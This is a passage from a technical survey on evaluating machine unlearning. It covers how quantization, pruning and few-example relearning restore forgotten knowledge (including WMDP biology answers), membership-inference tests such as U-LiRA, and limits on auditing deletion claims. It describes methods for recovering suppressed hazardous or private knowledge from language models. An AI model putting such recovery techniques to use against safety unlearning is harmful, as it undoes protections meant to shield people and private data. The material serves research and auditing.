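Suppose a weight was 0.42 in the original model and unlearning lowered it to 0.38. If quantization rounds to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.4 and the change disappears. Storing weights in four bits instead of eight leaves 16 possible values instead of 256, so evenly spaced values are 17 times as far apart and small changes are more likely to vanish. Some changes survive and become larger. For example, a weight that moved from 0.46 to 0.44 goes from 0.5 to 0.4 after rounding. Rounding therefore replaces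 many small, coordinated changes with fewer large ones, and only testing the quantized model can show whether the forgotten answers return.

In a 2024 study using MUSE, Zhang and others (a different group from the one that developed NPO) found that four-bit quantization restored a substantial part of what models had apparently forgotten. A small, informal replication on TOFU used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added pruning. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer about a forgotten author, which was 0.992 in the original model and 0.104 in a retrained one.

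| Model state | Gradient difference | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.067 |
| Eight-bit weights | 0.033 | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| Four-bit weights | 0.672 | 0.210 | 0.649 |
| 10% of weights pruned | 0.187 | 0.112 | 0.124 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 0.979 | 0.333 | 0.963 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 0.938 | 0.935 | 0.940 |

All three models appeared to have forgotten more than enough before compression. Eight-bit storage made little difference, but four-bit storage brought back much of what gradient difference and RMU had suppressed. SimNPO had changed the weights two to four times as much as the other methods, which may be why its effect survived rounding to four bits better. Pruning 30% of the weights undid the unlearning in all three models.

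Part of the reason is that, in one type of layer, 76% of the weights that gradient difference changed most were among the smallest tenth of all weights, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Pruning such a weight sets it to zero, which can largely cancel the change that unlearning made to it. A developer might easily miss this effect, because pruning 20% of the weights after gradient difference also raised utility from 0.465 to 0.637, close to the retrained model's 0.648.

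The replication's write-up gives the wrong number of TOFU authors, so its exact figures need confirmation. It also reports no results for a retrained model after compression. That control matters less here than in other recovery tests, because discarding weights is very unlikely to raise the probability of invented facts from 0.1 to above 0.9 in a model that never learned them.

### Relearning from a few examples

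In a relearning test, the evaluator trains the unlearned model a little further and asks the questions again. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that a model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning with RMU. Further training on only five examples from outside the forget set raised the score to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had before unlearning. The model answered roughly 400 more questions correctly, far more than it could have learned to answer from five unrelated examples.

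Other relearning tests retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts. The evaluator then has to ask about different facts, or the test will only measure what the model has just learned. In a 2024 study, Deeb and Roger retrained models on part of the forgotten material and tested them on facts that can't be inferred from that part. According to 新智元, accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning.

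Extra training on some facts can improve a model's accuracy on separate facts it never learned. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so had not been trained on its fictitious authors. They trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, then asked it about others. Accuracy on the other authors rose significantly, evidently because the invented biographies share patterns that make answers easier to guess. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that it had retained the facts.

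Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to tests that use an automated search to find a string of text that restores the answers. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so specifying the answers to 55% of 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits. In principle, the string could therefore contain all the answers it appears to recover. But 1,500 bits is only an upper limit, and the search in the experiment they criticise used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the rest.

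Their experiment on this point can also be interpreted in more than one way. They trained a small Llama model on the biology test itself until it had memorised the answers, then used that model and seven questions to find a string. Putting the string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers from the model that had memorised them, or may just have made the original model better at multiple-choice questions. Either way, a higher score after such a search doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

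Answer format matters here as well. With a similar string, an unlearned model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time but wrote out the right answer only 26.3% of the time. Multiple-choice scores thus overstated recovery, whereas in Shone and Dunlap's work they had understated the models' knowledge. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend testing several formats and disclosing how much information a test could have supplied.

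### The same recovery test on a retrained model

The experiment with Phi-1.5 suggests running every recovery test on a control model that never saw the forget set, as *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did. *PrivUn* fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, then unlearned a fifth of the personal details in the emails, such as people's contact information. It also fine-tuned a reference model on the news articles alone. It asked each model for the personal details directly, then with a few examples in the prompt, and finally after further training on 50 examples, with a varying number of passes over them.

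| Model | Direct questions | Examples in the prompt | After further training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 3 |
| Retrained reference | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 3 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 10 |
| DPO | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10 |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 10 |

The retrained model gave 13.1% of the details after training on the examples, although it had never seen the emails. Many work addresses follow from a person's name, so it could probably learn the pattern. This confirms Feng and colleagues' objection, but the effect is much too small to explain NPO's 56.8%. NPO had closed only 3.8 percentage points of the 47.5-point gap between the original and retrained models.

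DPO, which in this comparison trained the model to give a substitute answer, did worse still. The model gave none of the details when asked directly, but adding a few examples to the prompt, without changing the weights, raised the rate to 30.6%, slightly above the original model's. NPO's rate on the same test was too low, at 0.2% compared with the retrained model's 5.0%, so it missed even details that a model without the knowledge would guess correctly.

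RMU came closest to the reference after further training, even though it had ten passes over the examples instead of three, which should have made recovery easier. It may have left the model with little more of the targeted knowledge than a retrained model would have. But on questions about the news articles, which the model was supposed to retain, it scored 8.4, compared with 26.7 for the retrained model. A damaged model may relearn slowly because it has lost abilities that all its answers depend on, so a low recovery rate is good evidence of removal only if the model's utility has survived.

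Chen and colleagues repeated the test on dates and places of birth in TOFU. After further training, the original model gave 42% of the details, the model unlearned with NPO gave 38%, and the retrained model gave 2%. They compared the models' internal representations layer by layer and found that most methods had mainly changed the final layers. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that gradient ascent and NPO suppress an answer near the output.

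The same control is possible with image classifiers. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) compared unlearned and retrained models on forgotten CIFAR-10 images with tiny changes. For more than 7% of the images, the unlearned model showed signs of still recognising altered versions that the retrained model did not. A test of accuracy on the forget set would have missed this, because the two models could agree on the original image.

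### Text derived from the forget set

Recovery tests usually check for the same facts that the developer tried to remove, but a publisher or safety researcher may also want to remove what the model could infer from them. One sign of this problem came from Krishnan and colleagues' biographies, where facts survived in text that the unlearning had not covered. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the problem more generally by comparing scores on the forget set with scores on new text derived from it.

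To produce this text, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set and had it write and rephrase sentences. They kept fluent sentences that had become more likely after fine-tuning, which suggested a link with the forget set. They also required each sentence to be far from the forget set in the model's representations, so that it was not a close paraphrase. They used 100 of these sentences for each combination of model and forget set.

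The forget sets were a fantasy novel, toxic comments and WMDP's biology texts. Jia and colleagues used NPO and RMU to unlearn each one from three language models, then computed seven scores, including the probability of the text, several membership tests and a form of relearning. They called a score inconsistent if its average on the derived sentences differed from its average on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. Scores were inconsistent in 77 of 126 comparisons (61.1%).

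The problem was most common for the novel, where 38 of 42 results were inconsistent, compared with 17 for the toxic comments and 22 for the biology texts. In 68 of the 77 inconsistent results, the derived sentences appeared less forgotten than the original text. In the other nine they appeared more forgotten, and eight of these came from a single score, which compares a sentence's probability with how well a file-compression program can shrink it.

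Jia and colleagues deliberately looked for sentences likely to expose a difference, so the 61.1% does not estimate how often these scores mislead developers. When the team relaxed the required distance from the forget set, the differences became smaller and some nearly vanished. A few sentences are enough for their aim, which was to find counterexamples.

They also did not compare the results with a retrained model, because they considered retraining too expensive. A model never trained on the novel might still assign fairly high probability to many of the derived sentences, because it had learned about dragons and castles from other books. If the aim is only to remove the novel's influence, such a score could be correct.

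## Membership tests as evidence of forgetting

Recovery tests check what information a model can still give out. A training example can also leave traces that never appear in an answer, such as slightly higher confidence on a photograph than if the model had not been trained on it. Researchers use membership inference attacks to detect such traces in a model's outputs and guess whether an example was in its training data. These attacks are now commonly used to evaluate unlearning.

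### From membership to unlearning

Before membership tests were used on neural networks, geneticists used them to work out whether one person's DNA was present in a mixture from many people. For a trained model, the simplest test uses the loss, which is usually lower on examples the model trained on. The tester chooses a threshold and classifies every example with a lower loss as a member of the training set. If the test correctly identifies 70 of 100 members but wrongly includes 40 of 100 non-members, it is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

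Average accuracy can hide a serious leak. A test that identifies ten of the 100 members with certainty and guesses about everyone else is right only about 52.5% of the time, yet it exposes ten people. Researchers therefore often report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, which is the share of members a test catches when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members. Random guessing would catch 1%. Another common score, the AUC, is the probability that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

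Many attacks use shadow models, which the tester trains to learn how a model's outputs differ with and without a given example in its training data. The tester chooses the shadow models' training data and so knows which examples each one was trained on. A classifier trained on the shadow models' outputs can then be applied to the real model's outputs.

After unlearning, the tester has to distinguish examples that the model learned and then unlearned from examples it never saw. Hayes and colleagues describe this as a game. One player trains a model, unlearns a forget set, and flips a coin to decide whether to show the other player a forgotten example or an unseen one. The second player guesses which it is. If unlearning produced the same distribution of models as retraining, nobody could guess correctly more than 50% of the time. But a particular test may also do no better than 50% because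 it is weak.

### One rule for everyone or one for each example

Most work on unlearning has used population tests, which apply the same rule to every example. In one version, the tester trains a classifier to separate the losses of half the forget set from those of an equal number of test examples, then measures its accuracy on the other halves. In another, the tester trains a classifier to separate retained examples from test examples and counts how many forgotten examples it labels as non-members.

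Using the same membership rule for every example works badly because examples differ in difficulty. Any competent model will be confident about a clear photograph of a horse, whether or not it trained on that photograph, while moderate confidence about a blurred one may suggest that the model trained on it. A per-example test therefore uses a separate rule for each example.

Suppose a score rises with a model's confidence in the correct label. Example A averages 4 in retrained models and 2 in unlearned ones, while example B averages 2 in retrained models and 4 in unlearned ones. Scores for individual models are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Pooling the two examples gives the same distribution for retrained and unlearned models, with half the scores centered on 2 and half on 4, so a population test can do no better than chance. A per-example test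 can set a threshold of 3 for each example and count scores below it as a sign of unlearning for A and scores above it as a sign of unlearning for B. It will be right about 84% of the time, because the threshold is one standard deviation from each average.

### How U-LiRA works

The best-known per-example attack is LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, first adapted it to unlearning. Hayes and colleagues call their version U-LiRA. For each example, it works as follows:

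1. The tester trains many shadow models on random datasets that include the example, and applies the unlearning method to each. The tester also trains shadow models without the example.
2. In every shadow model, the tester finds the probability p of the correct label and rescales it to ln(p/(1 − p)). This spreads out probabilities close to 1. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88%, and a score of 4 to about 98%.
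3. The tester fits one Gaussian, or bell curve, to the scores from the unlearned shadow models and another to the scores from the models that never saw the example.
4. The tester computes the example's score in the model under test and reads off the height of each curve at that score. If these heights are u for the unlearned curve and r for the other, the estimated probability that the model unlearned the example is u/(u + r).

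The ratio u/r is the likelihood ratio, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test of the score can do better if the two curves are correct.

Suppose A scores 2.5 in the model under test. This is 0.5 units from the unlearned average and 1.5 from the retrained average, so u/r is about 2.7 and the estimated probability of unlearning is 73%. The same score for B gives a probability of 27%.

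### What the stronger test found

In 2024, Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA with population tests on seven unlearning methods for image classifiers. They trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images, so about 128 networks had seen any given image. For each network they drew 40 forget sets of 200 images from one class, which meant 10,240 unlearning runs. They used half of the resulting models as shadow models and the other half as targets. For comparison, they chose the most successful population test they had tried, which had the advantage that it could be trained on the target model's own outputs.

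Before unlearning, the population test and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. The two best unlearning methods were SCRUB and one that trains on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. After these methods, the population test's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population test's. If the population test was right 55% of the time, U-LiRA would have been right about 60% to 65% of the time. The methods did reduce the leak, but by less than the population test suggested.

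The effect varied between images. With every method, some images were easier to identify after unlearning than before. The result also depended on chance. Hayes and colleagues took one image and created 100 target models that had unlearned it and differed only in the random order of their training batches. On average, U-LiRA gave a probability of more than 90% that the models had unlearned the image rather than never seen it, but for ten of them it wrongly classified the image as unseen. A developer with one of those ten models would have concluded that unlearning had worked.

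The gap between the tests was also large in the experiment on Google's PaLM 2. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher throughout unlearning, except on the random strings. The examples were easy to detect because the model had trained on them for 15 passes and could complete every one from its prompt. The result is strong evidence about thoroughly memorised fine-tuning data, but weaker for text that appeared once in pretraining.

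### Over-unlearning

Over-unlearning means pushing the loss on an example past what it would be in a retrained model. In the PaLM 2 experiment, this made the random strings identifiable again after the second pass of unlearning, and U-LiRA's accuracy on them eventually reached 100%.

A simple loss threshold would miss this, because it treats any high loss as a sign that the model was not trained on the example. Suppose an example scores about 2 in retrained models and −3 in unlearned ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold test would count it as forgotten, while U-LiRA would identify it as unlearned more than 99% of the time.

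Kurmanji and colleagues had anticipated the problem and added a step called rewinding to SCRUB. The developer saves the model after every pass, measures the final model's error on validation examples of the same kind as the forget set, and then goes back to the saved model whose error on the forget set was closest to that figure. This provides a target without retraining, but only one for the whole forget set. In the example of A and B, the average score is 3 whether the model is retrained or unlearned, so a developer using an average would find nothing to correct even though A and B both have the wrong score after unlearning.

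### Harm to the examples that stay

Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who did not ask for their data to be removed. Hayes and colleagues ran U-LiRA on the retained images and found that NegGrad+, a version of gradient difference, had made nearly 70% of them easier to identify as training data. SCRUB and two other methods did the same to a significant fraction. This is probably because these methods train further on the retain set, so the model fits those images even more closely. Hayes and colleagues suggest doing this extra training with differential privacy.

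Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, report greater exposure of retained images even with full retraining. An existing population attack identified 80.3% of the retained CIFAR-10 images as members before the deletion and 90.9% after it. On three other image datasets, the rate rose by between 6.6 and 11.1 percentage points. These figures don't include how often the attack mislabelled unseen images as members, so part of the rise could come from the attack labelling more images as members, whether or not they were.

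Someone who can query the model both before and after unlearning has a further advantage, because they can compare the two versions to infer which examples were removed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) described such an attack in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, arguing that unlearning could itself create privacy risks. Fu and colleagues extended this approach to sort examples into forgotten, retained and unseen, and their attack was right 95.6% of the time on small photographs from 200 classes.

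That test used SISA, an exact unlearning method, so the attack's success is not evidence that the new model retained information about the forgotten images. The old model had trained on them and the new one had not, and the difference between their outputs revealed the deletion. An evaluator checking whether unlearning worked has to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, while a company worried about attackers also has to consider what its earlier releases reveal. Fu and colleagues found that releasing only the predicted label, training with dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network) or using differential privacy all weakened the attack. Dropout offered the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

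### Whether cheap tests at least rank methods correctly

One defense of population tests is that researchers mostly want to know which of two methods is better. Hayes and colleagues noticed that their population test ranked the methods in a similar order to U-LiRA. Dine, Furon and Faure (2025) rely on this observation in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*. They propose an addition to existing unlearning methods and use tests that need little compute to measure whether the addition helps.

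A test that understated every method's leakage by a similar amount would still rank the methods correctly. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) compared a population test with U-LiRA across many combinations of method and deletion task. The population test reported less leakage in 48 of 54 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and 53 of 54 on CIFAR-100, but it sometimes reported more. In one case on another dataset, the population test gave 68.6, while U-LiRA gave 50.6, about the same as guessing.

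*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that the choice of test could change the ranking of unlearning methods. One reason is that tests use different properties of the model's output. In *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning*, Lee, Shin and colleagues tested separate attacks based on the loss, the confidence in the correct label, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all the labels. They unlearned a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each attack's success rate on the unlearned model and on a retrained one, so zero is ideal.

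| Method | Loss | Entropy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 16.7 | 29.9 | 35.3 |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 6.4 | 7.4 | 17.8 |
| Bad-T | 10.0 | 2.5 | 19.3 |
| SalUn | 0.3 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| WIG | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

SalUn, which trains on random labels, did best on loss. Bad-T trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set, which raises the entropy of its outputs. It beat SalUn on entropy but did much worse on the other two properties. An attacker would use whichever property revealed the most, so a method that does well on only one of these tests offers little protection.

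The same paper also reports U-LiRA results from a different experimental setup. The attack was right 81.6% of the time after SalUn and 75.5% after ordinary training on the retain set. SalUn had looked far better than this simple baseline on all three population tests. The change of setup may explain part of the reversal, but the reversal is still a good reason not to assume that population tests rank unlearning methods correctly.

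### The price of shadow models

U-LiRA needs many trained models because every example needs its own pair of curves. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026), which still treats U-LiRA as the strongest per-example test for unlearning, used 128 shadow models and 128 target models on CIFAR-10. The computation quickly becomes impractical for language models. *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024) reports that preparing eight shadow models with 2.8 billion weights took 110 hours. At that rate, preparing 256 models would take almost five months, not counting any unlearning runs.

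Smaller shadow models save time, but they have to resemble the target model. In the same paper, eight shadow models from the Pythia family identified 72% of the members in a larger Pythia model at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 11% in Llama-7B. The paper proposes replacing shadow models with a few regression models, which gave competitive results in much less time.

*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) avoids shadow models by testing a whole group of examples for statistical dependence in the model's outputs. The test does not need the original training procedure or any labels. It suits a large forget set, but a group result cannot show whether the model has forgotten one person's record.

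### How much the tests can detect in language models

A membership test is useful for evaluating unlearning only if it could detect the examples before unlearning. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on pretrained models with 10 million to one billion weights, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked, whereas weaker attacks had not worked reliably, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. This means it ranked a random training document as a likelier member than a random unseen document less than 70% of the time.

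If a membership test's AUC falls from 0.6 before unlearning to 0.5 afterwards, the test detected little at the start and now does no better than chance. The model could still contain facts from the documents, since it can retain a fact repeated on many pages even if the test can't identify any one of those pages as training data. The same problem arose with Alon and Dar's narrow image classifiers, which had memorised little before unlearning.

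*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that researchers have overstated LiRA's power even on smaller models. The attack's advantage shrinks when developers use standard techniques to prevent overfitting. Hayes and colleagues trained their image classifiers without the usual random changes to the images, and the classifiers reached only 73% accuracy on test images, so this criticism may apply to their results.

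The paper also objects to the assumption that half of the candidates are members. If an attack catches 5% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, about 83% of the examples it flags are members when half of the candidates are, but only about 5% are when one candidate in a hundred is a member. This difference matters to an attacker searching for real training data, but less to an evaluator comparing unlearned and retrained models, who can choose equal numbers of forgotten and unseen examples. The paper still regards LiRA as a useful way to rank examples by risk.

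### Planting a signal in the training data

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, avoid shadow models by planting a signal before training. They choose some training images at random and add faint Gaussian noise, with standard deviation s, to every pixel value. They record the noise, z, and train the model on the altered images with their usual labels. The noise barely affects the model's accuracy.

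After unlearning the altered images, they take each clean original and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels. They then calculate

I = (g · z) / (s‖g‖),

which measures how closely the gradient lines up with the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, g and z are unrelated, and the values of I follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a trace remains, the mean is above zero.

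The signal in one image is weak. If the mean is 0.3, a test with a 1% false positive rate will detect only about 2% of the altered images. But altering 1.5% of CIFAR-10 gives 750 images, and the average of 750 unrelated values would typically be within about 0.04 of zero. An average of 0.3 would therefore be clear evidence of a trace, and finding it takes only one trained model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues applied this to eight methods, including gradient ascent and SCRUB, and allowed each up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. Most looked successful on a standard loss-based membership test, but using the planted noise, the researchers found that none had fully removed the altered images' influence from a ResNet-18. The results were similar for a version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews.

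They also planted 1,250 images meant to lower a classifier's overall accuracy, and it scored 69.6% on test data. Ten passes of ordinary training on the remaining data raised this to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining, while gradient ascent reduced accuracy to chance. But the same ordinary training usually failed against images designed to make the model misclassify particular targets, so success against one kind of planted data was a poor guide to success against another.

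Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because damaging examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, and in directions that clean data hardly affects. Their experiments on simple models supported both explanations, and Georgiev and colleagues' linear model also had the second problem. If this is right, damaging examples are an unusually hard test, and a method that fails on them might do better with ordinary records.

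Lee, Shin and colleagues dispute the result for faint noise. In their experiment, at a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected 1.02% of the altered images after SCRUB, almost exactly what guessing would give, and 2.93% after ordinary training on the retain set. They attribute SCRUB's success to a wider search for good settings. At least one approximate method can therefore succeed on faint noise, but their general procedure for choosing settings relied on comparisons with a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have.

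### Methods that hold up better

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 unlearning methods on five image datasets and two types of network, tuning each method and using ten random seeds. Gradient ascent was consistently among the worst. Two entries from a 2023 unlearning competition did best on a population test, and both resisted U-LiRA on CIFAR-10.

The first, Masked Small Gradients, combines the gradients from descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set. It resets the weights where the combined gradient is smallest, then trains on the retain set. The second, Convolution Transpose, swaps the rows and columns in the small grids of weights that the network applies across an image, then trains on the retain set. On average, it was about ten times faster than retraining.

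WIG, proposed by Lee, Shin and colleagues, works in a similar way. For each weight, it compares the distribution of gradients from the forget set with that from the whole training set. If the two are similar, the weight probably serves features that the forgotten and retained data share. Ordinary training on the retain set would tend to preserve such a weight, including the information it encodes from the forget set. WIG therefore resets a fixed share of these weights in each layer to random values and retrains the network on the retain set.

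All three methods discard or scramble part of the network and rebuild it from retained data. They resemble partial retraining more than gradient ascent, and should be less likely to overshoot because the rebuilding never pushes up the loss on the forget set. They require the developer to have kept the retained data. After WIG, U-LiRA was right 59.6% of the time, much closer to guessing than after SalUn, but the model classified only 81.5% of test images correctly, compared with 86.7% for SalUn.

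Damaging a model can even produce a good result on a population test. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 unlearned with Masked Small Gradients classified 38% of the forgotten images and 38% of the test images correctly, while a retrained model got 55% of each right. The population test compares a model's performance on forgotten images with its performance on test images, so the unlearned model got a nearly perfect score despite having become much worse at both.

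Population tests can also raise false alarms. In *Deep Unlearn*, one such test correctly identified 10% of the forgotten CIFAR-100 images as members of the forget set in all ten retrained ResNet-18 models, though none of the models had ever seen them. Independent guesses would do this for about one image in a thousand. Some images evidently produce losses that lead the test to label them as forget-set members, whatever the model trained on. If the test flagged the same images in an unlearned model, an evaluator would need the retrained models to know that the cause was not leftover memory.

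The results also depend on what is deleted. *Learning with Unlearning* proposes a method that reduced U-LiRA to chance when a ResNet-18 forgot a whole class in one dataset. But for forgetting individual CIFAR-10 images, no method tested was clearly better than leaving the original model unchanged. This conflicts with the more encouraging results in *Deep Unlearn*, where Cadet and colleagues also removed randomly chosen images. Their U-LiRA test may have been less sensitive because it used 640 unlearned models, a sixteenth as many as Hayes and colleagues used.

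*Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) also reports an encouraging result for its method, LOFT, which had an AUC close to 0.5 under both LiRA and RMIA, another strong attack. The paper describes LiRA's shadow models as simply trained with or without each example. U-LiRA's shadow models also go through unlearning, so they can reveal traces that the unlearning procedure leaves.

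Even U-LiRA can miss a clear difference between unlearned and retrained models, because it assumes that their scores follow bell curves. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case where the unlearned scores formed two separate clusters but had almost the same overall average and spread as the retrained scores. U-LiRA told them apart with only about 58% accuracy. Replacing the bell curves with a method that follows the shape of the data raised accuracy to nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 image, the same change raised it from 50.1% to 55.6%. Hayes and colleagues point out that anyone could give a model's outputs this two-cluster shape without retraining it, so a developer could pass the standard test with a model that is still easy to tell from a retrained one.

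## What an outside auditor can establish

Most tests of unlearning assume that the tester can do whatever the developer can, such as train extra models or read the training data. Someone who asks a company to delete her photographs usually has only the photographs and access to the company's public service. The company has the weights from before and after unlearning, the rest of the training data, and the training records, including saved copies of the weights, the examples in each batch and the settings. It also decides which test results to publish. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a provider could present only the favourable results, since a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another.

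### What each level of access allows

*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a language model, each including the one before. An evaluator of a released model sees only its outputs or losses. A two-checkpoint auditor also has the model from before unlearning and can measure how much the loss on each record changed. A white-box auditor can inspect the weights and gradients as well. An auditor might also get the training records, or the code and enough computing power to run it. The table shows what each kind of access could establish.

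| What the auditor has | What the auditor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the unlearned model | Whether the model still gives the information when asked | Whether the weights still hold it |
| Outputs from before and after unlearning | Whether the requested data changed more than other data | Whether the change matches retraining |
| Weights of both models | Whether further training or internal changes bring the information back | Whether a better recovery test would succeed |
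| Code for training and unlearning | How well the procedure works on data the auditor chooses | Whether the developer used it on the real model |
| Training records | Whether the recorded steps lead to the final weights | Whether the records are genuine |

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) ranks output checks as the weakest form of assurance and says a trustworthy audit requires access to the model's internal representations. Access to the model's internals matters most for unlearning methods that change only the prompt or the decoding procedure. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these methods leave the weights unchanged, so an auditor who has the weights can immediately recover the original information.

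For methods that do change the weights, the same paper scores a recovery test by measuring the model's error in reproducing the forgotten text, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after an auditor modifies the model to recover the text. A fall in error from 0.9 to 0.1, for example, would show that the method had only suppressed the text.

More access doesn't help if the auditor's score is unsound. In *Deep Unlearn*, for example, a membership test flagged some images as training data for retrained models that had not been trained on them. *Deletion You Can Check* therefore starts by testing whether exact retraining gives the expected result on the chosen score. The auditor needs a retrained model for this step, and then measures how much the score changes without any deletion. A model passes only if membership traces are removed, the change targets the requested data, utility is preserved and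 the numerical results are valid, all for the same seed and checkpoint, so a developer can't combine the best results from several runs.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tests the unlearning procedure instead of a finished model. In each of many runs, the auditor randomly chooses which of several batches to add to the training data, trains a model, unlearns those batches, and guesses from the resulting model which ones were added. If the procedure met the formal definition with ε at 1 and δ at zero, a guess about a single batch could be right at most e/(1 + e), or 73%, of the time, so an auditor who was right 90% of the time over many runs would have refuted the guarantee. The test requires many training runs, so it suits small models, and it can't show that the developer used the same procedure on the deployed model.

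### The argument that only the procedure can be audited

An auditor with both the weights and the training records still might not be able to tell whether a developer trained on a particular example. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues for this in three steps.

Their first premise is that the same weights can result from training with or without a given example. A training step uses only the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. If the gradients of single examples have a total variance v, the probability that the average over b examples lies more than a distance e from the overall mean is at most

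v / (b·e²).

With v = 1 and e = 0.1, this is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Large batches from the same source therefore tend to produce almost the same step, regardless of which examples they contain. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one whose training steps could be reproduced, within that tolerance, from a completely separate dataset. The proof assumes the developer can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data.

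They infer from this that an auditor cannot tell from the weights alone whether the developer used the example. Suppose two people submit the same photograph and one of them asks for its deletion. Training on the other copy could have produced the same model, so a definition based only on the weights would count the original model as already unlearned. Training records don't settle the question either. An auditor can repeat each recorded step and confirm that it leads to the next saved weights, but this shows only that the history supplied by the developer under audit is plausible.

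Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and they compare it to differential privacy, which is also a guarantee about an algorithm and not about any one result. An auditor would have to establish that the procedure removes an example's influence and that the developer carried it out.

The conclusion is a strong objection to any definition based on a single set of weights, but a weaker one to the formal definition of approximate unlearning, which compares the probabilities with which two procedures produce different models. Leaving the model unchanged does not meet that definition if retraining would be extremely unlikely to produce the original weights. Thudi and colleagues reply that even the probabilities could match if the developer controls how training selects its batches. But a definition can fix the selection rule in advance, and they recommend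 constraining the training process and auditing whether the developer kept to the constraints.

### How closely substitute records match

The first premise is only that another training history could exist. It doesn't establish that a developer could produce a convincing one, which Thudi and colleagues tested on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits. With batches of 1,000 images, substitute records reproduced single training steps with an error of about 10⁻⁶, measured as the distance between the two sets of weights.

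An auditor needs to know whether an honest record would also produce an error of that size. Repeating a step rarely gives identical weights, because processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these differences on four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights. For LeNet on digits, repeating a step produced a difference of about 10⁻⁸ on the same processor and 10⁻⁷ on a different one. An error of 10⁻⁶ is ten to a hundred times larger than these differences.

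They then compared the noise with the errors from existing ways of producing substitute records. When every example in a batch had to be removed, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, at standard 32-bit precision and in one 16-bit format. In bfloat16, a less precise format that developers often use for language models, honest errors are larger, and the gap narrowed to about a hundredfold. When only one example had to be removed, the errors ranged from about 10 to nearly 100,000 times the honest level. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, they were sometimes no larger than honest noise.

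One convincing step is not enough, because an example normally appears once per pass over the data. If a network trains for 24 passes of 100 steps each, the example appears in 24 of the 2,400 steps. An auditor who repeats all 2,400 needs only one clear mismatch, but this takes as much computation as the training itself. If the auditor repeats a random 5% of the steps, the chance of missing all 24 is about 29%.

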